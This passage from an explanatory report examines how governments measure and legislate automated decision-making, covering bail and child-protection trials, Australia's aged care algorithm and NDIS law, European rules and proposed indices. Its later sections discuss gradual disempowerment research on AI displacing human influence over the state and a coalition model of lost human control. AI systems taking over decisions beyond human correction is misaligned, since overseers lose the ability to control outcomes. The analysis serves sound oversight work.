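The test doesn't show whether the software or the official was right. If the software is better than the staff, the 1,000 changes could be improvements. But an agency that knows the number can at least treat those decisions as the software's and stop citing the official's signature as a safeguard for them.

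### One judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran this test in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). In these hearings, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money with the court (cash bail) or can leave on a signed promise to return. One formula uses nine factors about the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in a random selection of cases.

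| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Departures when the formula recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Departures when it recommended release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge required cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

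Showing the judge the recommendation moved about 5.6 in every 100 decisions towards it, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 10. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail after seeing them. The overall override rate of 24.5% doesn't show that the judge rejected harsh recommendations more often than lenient ones.

The last row shows why tracking only totals can mislead. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, so the court's published statistics would have shown no change, even though the recommendation seems to have affected which people had to pay.

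Seeing the formula's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment let the researchers compare the two groups' error rates without fully measuring either, and they found no significant difference. They also calculated that following the formula every time, with no overrides by the judge, would have been worse in this court, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have had to post bail.

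The trial's main limitation is that it covered a single judge, as *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out. Another judge might follow the recommendation much more or much less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that several recent studies found frequent overrides. It also cites a study of 62 judges in which only some did better than the algorithm, so a high override rate doesn't guarantee good judgement.

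### When a score helps without being obeyed

Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial in a Colorado county's child protection service. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss new reports of abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. About 170 workers took part between November 2020 and March 2022, and the trial covered 4,681 children. For a random group of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would go into foster care within two years. The team could not see a score for the other families.

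Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among the children whose scores workers could see. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.046), so it needs repeating elsewhere.

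The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But they chose different families, and their meeting notes changed. A test that only counted agreement with the software might have missed both changes. The teams appear to have spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on what had changed in the home since the last report. The score summarised the history but did not take the new allegation into account, so the workers had something of their own to add.

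Software can influence an official's decision without moving it towards the software's answer. An agency that tests this influence by showing officials the answer in some cases and withholding it in others should therefore compare the decisions and what happened afterwards, as well as how often officials agreed with the software.

### How far can one trial be trusted?

The influence of risk scores also changes over time. Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when Virginia introduced them for sentencing, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises their findings. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but were lenient to young defendants whatever their score. They also used the scores less over time, so a trial in the first year would have overstated the scores' later effect.

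The trial may change how officials behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who relies more on recommendations the more often they appear. If real officials behave like that, a trial that hides half of the recommendations will understate how much officials defer when they see every one. This is a mathematical model, not a finding about actual judges, but an agency could test it by hiding a different share of recommendations in different offices.

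Officials may also lose the skills that the comparison depends on. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) argues that reliance on AI can erode an institution's expertise and make it harder to take a task back. Officials who have worked with a tool for ten years might decide badly when it is hidden. The tool would then look indispensable in the test, partly because the agency had stopped training people to work without it.

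Agencies that object to hiding useful information can instead ask for the official's view first, then show the recommendation and record any change. This is easier to run and gives a before-and-after answer for every case. However, officials who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so this version probably underestimates how much they would defer to the recommendation in normal work.

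Neither version suits risk selection of the Dutch kind, because the officials who examined benefit applications never saw the risk score.

### What counts as meaningful intervention?

An agency could escape the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve", unless regulators insist that the person's involvement is real. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on draft guidance about this in March 2025 and published its guidance that July. The draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on European guidelines, research, the few relevant court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff.

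The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidance distinguishes substantive from symbolic oversight and has four parts, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. Under the final guidance, the person reviewing a case must consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

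That requirement is harder to meet than it may sound. The Colorado teams met it because they always read the new allegation. Michigan's investigators often did not, because their rules treated a missing reply as fraud. The Australian officials did not meet it either when they judged a job seeker's excuse but left the cancellation to the software.

Guidance of this kind describes the conditions under which a person can decide. An agency might meet all of them on paper, with trained staff and a working override button, and still have officials who follow the software almost every time they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Only a comparison like the one above would reveal this pattern.

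### A result that assessors have to accept

Australia's aged care system has removed most of the ambiguity about who decides by telling its assessors not to override the algorithm's result. Assessors fill in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), when they visit older people who have applied for government-funded care. An algorithm uses the answers to set a funding level for ongoing help at home or to classify the person as ineligible. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision.

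Government guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. That changed when a new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, includes the new instructions. For continuing home support, the tool's outcome "must be accepted by the assessor". Assessors can depart from it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They may not move someone from level 3 to level 4, even if they think the person needs more help.

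The reports that assessors can't override the tool are correct for continuing home support, which is the tool's main use. The software has an override button and prompts anyone who uses it to give a reason, but the department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts. An override rate from this system would be close to zero, and it wouldn't measure how often assessors defer to the tool or agree with it, because they are following an instruction. A national count could still treat these as decisions by officials, since a delegate issues each one.

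The department defends the rule on grounds of consistency. It argues that funding is limited and that people with similar needs should get the same level of it wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument, because individual overrides could bring back differences between assessors that have nothing to do with need. But it depends on the algorithm measuring need well enough that its results don't have to be corrected.

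There is little evidence on whether the algorithm was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. The department built it on about 22,000 assessments from a trial in 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data, and the consultants mainly judged whether the data could support a classification that would work alongside existing funding assessments. Their remit did not include judging whether the system was good enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's account of a Senate hearing, reports that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

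Aged Care Guide reports evidence from another Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department cites the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones. Both accounts can be true, because the department used those assessments to design and adjust the algorithm, which is different from testing the finished version with binding results.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

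The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026 (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026) and reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the system turned answers into results. The department had published details of the algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.

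The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, and appeals can't provide that estimate. By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 came from people with no legal standing to ask. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review. The low number of requests isn't reassuring, given how few people appealed in Michigan.

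The department could find out more by asking each assessor to enter the level they think is right before the tool's result appears. Comparing the two would show how many people's funding depends on the ban. A panel of clinicians could then examine a sample of the disagreements, some of which would turn out to be mistakes by assessors.

In June 2026 the government made it easier for assessors to correct wrong answers in the questionnaire, but they still cannot change the funding result, according to HelloCare (2026). An assessor who thinks a result is too low could use discretion by going back and describing the person's needs as more severe, and this would not appear in the override figures.

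The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. By then the Senate had passed a bill to restore human judgement, but it had not cleared the lower house by July, and a Senate committee repeated the call in November, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The government plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of the algorithms, to report in the first half of that year.

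### Assistants that leave nothing to override

An override rate can be calculated only when a system makes a recommendation to compare with the official's decision. General-purpose assistants, such as the chatbots that large US agencies have given to thousands of employees, often make no recommendation. For example, an official may ask for a summary of a long file, read it and then decide.

Suppose an applicant for disability benefit missed a medical examination, and a doctor's letter on page 63 of the file explains why. If the summary mentions the missed examination but leaves out the letter, the official may refuse the claim. The records would show a human decision with no automated recommendation and no override. The official might sincerely report having decided alone, and would have no reason to suspect that the summary had left anything out.

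The Colorado trial suggests that this kind of influence can be strong, since a single number changed what experienced social workers discussed. A summary selects which facts to present, so its effect could well be larger, for better or worse. A good summary might draw attention to a letter that a tired official would have missed.

Agencies can adapt the shown-versus-withheld test, but it takes more work because the software gives no answer to compare with the official's. An agency could have pairs of officials decide copies of the same files. In some pairs, both officials would work from the full file alone, and in others one of them would also get the software's summary. If the first group disagreed on, say, 12% of files and the second on 15%, the summary would probably be changing some outcomes, and the agency could then examine the files on which the officials disagreed. The agency can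 run this test only if it knows who is using an assistant. When staff use one on their own initiative, neither the agency nor an auditor can tell which decisions it was used for.

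## How have laws widened what computers may decide?

Officials who ask a chatbot to summarise a file may leave no countable record. Laws that let computers make decisions are easier to trace because parliament publishes them with dates. Counting these laws can track the permission back for decades, but it doesn't measure how much the permission is used. Australia is a good place to start because its federal parliament has mostly given this permission Act by Act, in nearly the same words.

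### A clause meant for debt deductions

In 2001 the Australian parliament added section 6A to the law on running the benefits system. The section lets the Secretary, who heads the department, use computer programs "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions" under social security law. It also treats a computer's decision as the Secretary's own, so a claimant cannot argue that a refusal is invalid because no authorised person made it.

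Section 6A was part of a bill about debt recovery. According to Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, the government explained that a computer would automatically deduct money people owed it from their benefits. But the section's wording also covers grants, refusals and cancellations, and Jobberns and Guihot read it as covering discretionary decisions as well as routine ones. The section does not relax the rules that the Secretary has to follow, so Robodebt was unlawful even with it in force.

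The same bill added a nearly identical section to the law on family payments. Parliament repeated the wording for pension contributions in 2003, consumer credit in 2009 and child support in 2012. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) lists migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements among the other areas with such clauses. Some clauses cover more than decisions. Section 101B in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* (1953), an online copy of the statute, covers any "administrative action", a term that usually includes carrying out duties as well as making decisions. But unlike section 6A, it applies to only one part of its Act.

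Jobberns and Guihot read the speeches, debates and official explanations behind 35 of these laws and found that most of the clauses had passed with little or no debate. Many were small items in bills that changed several Acts at once. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, recommended that computers make final decisions only where the law left no discretion, but the 2009 and 2012 clauses still used the old, broad wording.

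The Attorney-General's Department reports that newer clauses allowing automated decisions usually come with safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells agencies that want new legislation to name a person who will be responsible for the computer's decisions. It warns them that Senate committees will check whether any of those decisions involve discretion.

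### Why 35, 46 and 64 are not a trend

There have been three counts of the Australian laws that let computers make decisions. Jobberns and Guihot found 35 in 2024, the Attorney-General's Department found 46 by November that year, and the information commissioner's office found 64 in October 2025. The counts used different methods, and most of the difference between them probably comes from how thorough each search was rather than from growth in the number of laws.

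Sources also mix up their units. The department counted 46 Acts, but *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee, describes them as 46 separate provisions. An Act can contain more than one provision. Jobberns and Guihot conclude from their 35 Acts that parliament has authorised at least 35 agencies, but the commissioner's 64 statutes cover only 23 agencies. A proper series would need a single search of the statute book that sorted every clause by the year it took effect.

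### The disability insurance law of 2026

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 774,000 Australians. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth of the scheme's costs and reduce fraud. The bill would also let the agency that runs the scheme automate some of its work, including decisions that require judgement. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, covers automation in about half a page.

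The government's fullest account of the rules is Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which describes the bill after the House of Representatives amended it on 1 July. The Senate amended it again on 18 August, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no changes on automation. The memorandum's rules should therefore match those in the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), listed as No. 66 of 2026 with the date 20 August.

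The law covers three kinds of mental act: exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being "satisfied" that a claim is valid. A computer may perform them only after these steps:

1. The power must come from a section on a list in the Act, or from one that the minister has added. Parliament can veto the minister's additions.
2. The agency's chief executive arranges in writing for a program to use the power, and may not delegate this task.
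3. The chief executive publishes a draft procedure at least seven days before making it final. The procedure works like a decision tree, in which certain circumstances always lead to a certain outcome.
4. The chief executive must be satisfied that a computer can establish those circumstances objectively.
5. Any case that does not fit the procedure goes to an official.

In the memorandum's example, the software could approve a claim for a piece of equipment if the item is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. Otherwise an official would decide.

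The Act's own list has four sections. Three concern payments, and the government justifies automating these mainly by their volume. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, many of them already with the help of computers, and could not process them all by hand. Section 33, the fourth, sets out what must go into a person's plan under the older planning system. The government says it wants software to sort supports into groups under this section, but the Parliamentary Library describes the power as covering approval of those plans, which is much more than sorting. As in 2001, the wording seems to allow more than the stated purpose requires.

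The minister may add any other section of the Act. The government is considering automating the tests of an applicant's age and residence, which are fairly simple. It has not decided how far to automate the new planning system, which will set people's budgets.

### Can a fixed procedure exercise discretion?

The government argues that the procedure keeps computers away from true discretion, because software settles the cases in which an official would always reach the same answer and people handle the rest. This describes the equipment example reasonably well. Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, reply that judgement means considering the individual case, which a fixed procedure cannot do.

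A case can match every listed circumstance and still be unusual. The new law generally gives people 90 days to make a claim, instead of two years, and allows late claims only in exceptional circumstances. The memorandum treats the time limit as something a computer can check by counting the days, but a computer can't easily judge whether a long stay in hospital was exceptional. The procedure would have to send late claims with a possible excuse to an official, and the Act leaves it to the chief executive to make sure that it does.

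Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. This would protect people from the worst mistakes, since a wrongly approved wheelchair cushion does less harm than a wrongly refused one. But it would also mean more work for officials. If the agency refused even 1% of 660,000 daily claims, and each refusal involved some judgement, they would have to examine 6,600 a day. It might work better to let software refuse claims, but only on grounds that have no exceptions.

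They also object that the minister can extend automation without a new Act, and that only the chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a better one. The second objection is hard to answer. The government says the restriction puts responsibility at the top. But if software decided all 660,000 claims a day and got one in 10,000 wrong, one person would have 66 mistakes to correct each day. People can still complain, or seek a review where the law allows one, but only if they notice the mistake.

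The Commonwealth Ombudsman was less critical. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Anderson (2026) welcomed the safeguards but warned that legal requirements alone cannot guarantee fair and lawful decisions. Anderson added that the chief executive's power to correct mistakes does not replace the duty to make the system lawful from the start.

The submissions had a modest effect. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the House amendments, lists only one change to automation, the seven-day notice. The bill kept the minister's power and the limits on the chief executive's power. Still, the public debated these clauses before they became law, which rarely happened with the earlier ones.

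Some of the safeguards are weaker than they first appear. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the software acts lawfully, but failing to do so does not by itself make a decision invalid. The government says that this avoids casting doubt on thousands of payments, and that people can still go to court. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the chief executive replaced or found to be wrong, but it need not include the number of such actions. Readers could therefore learn that the software wrongly refused transport claims, but not how often.

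### Is the 2026 law really the broadest?

Brennan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier Australian law expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion, but Jobberns and Guihot say the older clauses already cover discretionary decisions. The two statements are compatible because section 6A covers every decision the Secretary can make but does not mention discretion.

As written, section 6A gives the broader permission. It does not list powers or require a published procedure or objective circumstances. But a court might read it narrowly, since a general power to use computers need not mean that a computer can be "satisfied" of something. The 2026 law removes much of that doubt for the decisions it covers, but it sets more conditions. Whether it leads to more automation depends largely on what the minister adds.

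### How Europe limits automated decisions

The GDPR generally bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Governments rely mainly on its exception for decisions allowed by national law, which must include suitable safeguards. The exception does not mention discretion, so each country can decide whether to let computers make discretionary decisions.

| Law | When software may decide alone | Discretion |
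|---|---|---|
| Germany, general administrative procedure | When another legal rule permits it | Excluded |
| Finland, general administrative procedure | When people have written the rules in advance | Excluded if the case needs individual judgement |
| Norway, benefits agency | When the process is sound and protects personal data | Excluded unless the outcome is beyond doubt |
| Sweden, general administrative procedure | In general | Not mentioned |
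| United Kingdom, data protection | In general, with safeguards and tighter limits for sensitive data | Not mentioned |
| Australia, section 6A | For any social security decision | Not mentioned |
| Australia, disability insurance | For listed powers | Included if the circumstances are objective |

Germany's general rule, from 2017, is the strictest in the table, but tax and social security have their own provisions, which let software decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Those two fields account for a large share of any government's decisions, so the general rule may affect fewer cases than its wording suggests.

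Norway's and Australia's rules are both meant to separate easy cases from hard ones. Norway's test is whether the outcome of the case is beyond doubt, while Australia's is whether the case matches circumstances chosen in advance. Norway's wording better protects someone whose case is unusual in a way nobody predicted, although a computer still has to detect the doubt.

Sweden and Finland both automated decisions before their general laws allowed it. In Sweden, a single sentence in the general law has let agencies make decisions automatically since July 2018, but at least 63 of the 112 automated processes that the Swedish auditors counted were already running by the end of 2009. In Finland, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax agency's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis, and a general law followed in 2023. The Finnish law requires people to write the rules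 in advance, which prevents learned models from deciding cases. Agencies must also publish a formal decision before they start using a system, which gives outsiders a record of its use.

Britain had a computer clause before Australia did. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general rule Britain had inherited from the GDPR. Organisations may now use software alone to make most decisions with significant effects, if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter limits. The change probably matters less for benefits, where the 1998 clause already applied, than for public bodies that had no such clause.

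All these rules depend on the line between deciding and helping to decide. The EU's highest court moved that line in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a government risk score that officials nearly always follow, but courts would first need evidence of how officials use it.

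### What a yearly index would show

An index of legal powers would list every clause that lets a computer decide, with its date, the agency and the powers it covers. It would also grade each clause by how it treats discretion, using the categories in the table's last column. "Not mentioned" should be a separate grade, not ranked between the others, because nobody can be sure how a court would read a clause that doesn't mention discretion.

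Jobberns and Guihot date six Australian clauses, which give a rough idea of what a full index would show for the country. Two are from 2001, one from 2003, one from 2009 and two from 2012, and none mentions discretion. If Brennan and colleagues are right, the 2026 law would be the first graded "included". Seven clauses are too few to show whether such clauses spread steadily, but a full index could show this.

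The index would be most useful for tracking later changes. If the minister opened ten more sections of the disability law to automation in 2027, the number of Acts with a computer clause would not change, but the number of sections open to automation under this law would rise from 4 to 14. Delegation creep happens through additions like these, each of which might be too technical to make the news. Anyone could count them, because the minister has to make each one in a public legal instrument.

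Agencies can leave systems out of a public register, but the statutes they rely on are public, so the index could be compiled without their cooperation. This would take some legal skill and a lot of reading. Researchers could also extend the index back to 2001 without relying on anyone's memory.

Counting clauses would be a poor way to compare countries. Sweden's one-sentence general permission would count as one clause, against at least 64 Australian statutes, yet it covers agencies across the whole government. Even within Australia, section 6A would count once although it covers all of social security. The index should therefore record how much each clause covers, and readers should pay more attention to changes within a country than to totals.

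An agency may also never use a clause, or may have automated its decisions years before it had one. Comparing the index with a register would help identify these mismatches. A system that decides cases without a clause may be unlawful, as Finland's automated tax system turned out to be.

Decision support is a larger gap. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires express authority only where a system itself makes a decision under legislation, and the government agrees that software that recommends an outcome to an official doesn't need it. Under this approach, the Dutch benefits model would have needed no clause, although it influenced which families were investigated. Software also needs no clause to apply a change that takes effect by law without anyone deciding it. The government says this category includes part of the minister's new power to cut funding for whole groups of disability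 supports.

Lawmakers can also remove discretion before they automate a decision. Under the new planning system, rules will set out a method for turning an assessment of a person's needs into a budget. If the method leaves no room for judgement, a clause allowing a computer to apply it would look harmless in the index, because the clause would cover no discretionary decisions. The Netherlands did much the same in 1990, when it replaced a prosecutor's judgement about speeding with fixed fines. To catch such changes, the index would need a second list, of laws that replace an official's judgement with a formula. That list would be harder to compile, because these laws need not mention computers.

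## How could the shift be tracked with numbers?

An index of legal powers records which decisions the law lets computers make, and a register lists the systems that agencies disclose. Neither measures how much officials, or the politicians above them, can still decide. Researchers who worry about AI's long-term effect on society have proposed ways to measure this, and some of their ideas would also work in a benefits office.

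### Signs that a state needs people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose influence over the state even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They say states serve citizens partly because of elections and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, and need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders, to run offices and enforce laws. If AI produced most of the taxable wealth and did most of the administrative work, a government would have less reason to do what citizens wanted, and elections might continue but have less effect on policy. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their taxpayers.

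They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough measure of whether people can understand it. They would also track AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and the security services, and how much democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They concede that there is often no outside standard for judging how well such a system serves people. They also leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

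Complexity is a doubtful indicator for administration, because governments often simplify a law to automate it. The Dutch switch to fixed speeding fines made the rule easier to understand but left officials no say in individual cases.

Counts of automated decisions may understate the importance of AI's role in policy-making. If software drafts a regulation, the count stays the same, even though that regulation may govern millions of automated decisions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. The security services are the hardest to track because the US inventory and the Dutch audit office's survey both leave out national security systems.

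Part of the influence of democratic mechanisms can be measured. For example, an agency could report how long its software takes to reflect a change in the law. In the Australian job-seeker case, the delay was about 27 months.

A high automation rate does not prove that influence has been lost. The Swedish agencies in the 2019 count had automated most of their decisions, but parliament could still change the rules that the software applied.

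### Who can settle the outcome?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, take a more exact approach. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition with nobody to spare, so if any member leaves, the rest can no longer settle the outcome alone. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

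- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle outcomes
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are people

Suppose three officials, Anna, Ben and Carla, decide appeals about taxi licences by majority vote. Any two of them can settle an appeal, so there are three minimal coalitions, each a pair of people. The agency then replaces Carla with a program, and later replaces Ben as well.

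| Panel | Minimal coalitions | Can people decide alone? | Can software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Three pairs of people | Yes | No |
| Two people, one program | One pair of people, two mixed pairs | Yes | No |
| One person, two programs | Two mixed pairs, one pair of programs | No | Yes |

After a program replaces Carla, Anna and Ben can still settle every appeal together. Once a second program replaces Ben, the two programs can decide alone, and Anna gets her way only if one of them agrees with her. A minimal coalition still has two members, so tracking only its size would show no change. Similarly, an agency could replace two members of a five-person panel with software and leave people in control, then hand control to the software by replacing a third. Each replacement looks the same when it happens, which is a good reason to track the composition of coalitions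 over time, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce people's power to decide. An organisation may take people out of a decision, which they call disenfranchisement, or give AI a vote, which they call AI enfranchisement. Under agenda control, AI determines which options people see. Suppose everyone on the panel is human, but software chooses which 50 of 500 appeals they hear. Every minimal coalition is still a pair of people, even though the panel never sees the other 450 appeals. The Dutch childcare benefit model had a similar influence. To measure this influence, a researcher would have to treat choosing the files as a separate decision that the software makes alone.

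In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition can settle every choice. A jury whose twelve members must all agree has the same structure, so it is worrying only if the coalition contains few people or none. Moon and Boudreaux suggest a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields. If every minimal coalition had to include a person, the three-member panel could have one program but not two.

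### Applying the model to an office

Most administrative decisions never go to a panel, but the model is still useful for working out who can bring about each outcome. Under the design Michigan's consultants proposed, an examiner could have accepted the software's finding of fraud without approval but would have needed a manager's approval to reject it, so it would have taken one person to find a claimant guilty and two to clear them. In Australian aged care, staff must accept the algorithm's funding level for continuing home support, so the minimal coalition for that outcome is the algorithm alone.

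An agency mapping its decisions this way would have to list each kind of decision, its possible outcomes, and who can start, change or block each one. Statutes, work instructions and software access rights contain most of this information. The job is manageable, since the Swedish auditors found 112 automated processes at 13 agencies, an average of fewer than nine each.

Such a map would overstate the power of an official who signs everything. Correcting for that requires evidence of how officials behave, such as a test that hides some recommendations from them. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux also suggests tracking how much time people have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles. Case systems often record time already, and an official who approves a 60-page file in 20 seconds has probably not read it. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how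 each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### What could critics object to?

The model treats each panel member as a separate vote, but two programs may not be independent. Anna's vote matters only when the programs disagree. If they disagree in 20 of 100 appeals, she settles those 20, but if both run the same underlying model, they may never disagree and she settles none. The list of coalitions is the same in both cases, so a map of coalitions should also record who supplies each program. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly warns that, across society, a few AI models could in effect make decisions that millions of different people once made.

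It is also unclear which people to count. A minister who can order the panel to switch its programs off has no vote on any appeal, but may have more power than anyone who does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having limited influence at a given moment from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to regain influence. By that standard, an agency that could return to manual work within a month has given up much less than one that could not. Moon and Boudreaux partly allow for this by recommending that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

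*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the deeper objection that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Parents mostly want child benefit to arrive on time and in the right amount, and voters want parliament to set that amount. Full automation can satisfy both groups, even though no official belongs to any decisive coalition.

Researchers also do not agree on what they are trying to measure. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to clearly define gradual disempowerment. These difficulties make the coalition model better suited to examining one process at a time than to producing a national score.

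### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

A simpler measure starts with the count of automated decisions and gives each kind of decision a weight that reflects its stakes:

weighted share = Σ (weight × automated decisions) / Σ (weight × all decisions)

A hypothetical agency makes a million decisions a year. Of these, 900,000 are routine, and software alone makes 90% of them, or 810,000. The other 100,000 are adverse, such as refusals, cuts and fines, and software alone makes 10% of them, or 10,000. The plain automated share is 820,000 out of a million, or 82%.

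If each adverse decision counts as 20 routine ones, the total becomes 900,000 + 2,000,000 = 2,900,000, and the automated part becomes 810,000 + 200,000 = 1,010,000. The weighted automated share is then 35%.

If the agency then raises the automation of adverse decisions from 10% to 30%, another 20,000 decisions a year go against people without an official looking at the case. The plain share rises from 82% to 84%, a change few readers of an annual report would notice. The weighted share rises from 35% to 49%.

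| Weight of an adverse decision | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain share) | 82% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 69% |
| 20 | 35% | 49% |
| 100 | 17% | 35% |

The measured level of automation depends heavily on the weights, so calling an agency "35% automated" would mean very little. The change from year to year is more informative if the weights stay the same.

Even then, the weighted share can change when the agency has automated nothing new. In a recession, adverse decisions might double to 200,000, with software still making 10% of them. The weighted share would fall from 35% to 25%, although software would now make 20,000 adverse decisions a year instead of 10,000. Price statisticians avoid a similar problem by keeping the basket of goods constant. An agency could likewise apply each year's automation rates to a base year's caseload. It should also publish the number of adverse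 decisions that software makes alone, which is probably the most useful figure.

"Adverse" needs a definition that agencies can't easily reinterpret. A workable definition would cover any decision that gives a person less than they asked for or had before, or that demands money from them. It would still miss the Swedes with outdated incomes, because the agency had approved their claims.

### Who should set the weights?

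An agency shouldn't set its own weights, because it could make a new system look harmless by lowering the weight of the decisions that system makes. It would be better for a statistics or audit office to set them after consulting people who have received such decisions. The office could consider how much money is at stake, how long the effect lasts and how hard the decision is to reverse. Money alone is a poor guide, since a €500 fine that is a nuisance to one person may use up another's food budget for a month.

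The weights should also be set before anyone sees the results, because they can determine whether the trend goes up or down. Suppose the invented agency cuts the automated share of routine decisions from 90% to 80% and raises the automated share of adverse decisions from 10% to 13%. Software then makes 90,000 fewer routine decisions and 3,000 more adverse ones. The weighted share rises only if an adverse decision counts for more than 30 routine ones, so someone who chose the weight afterwards could report either an increase or a decrease.

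No weight is scientifically correct, and a dispute over whether to use 20 or 50 could last for years. The practical solution is to publish the underlying counts for each kind of decision alongside the official weighted share, so critics can apply their own weights.

### What a yearly return would contain

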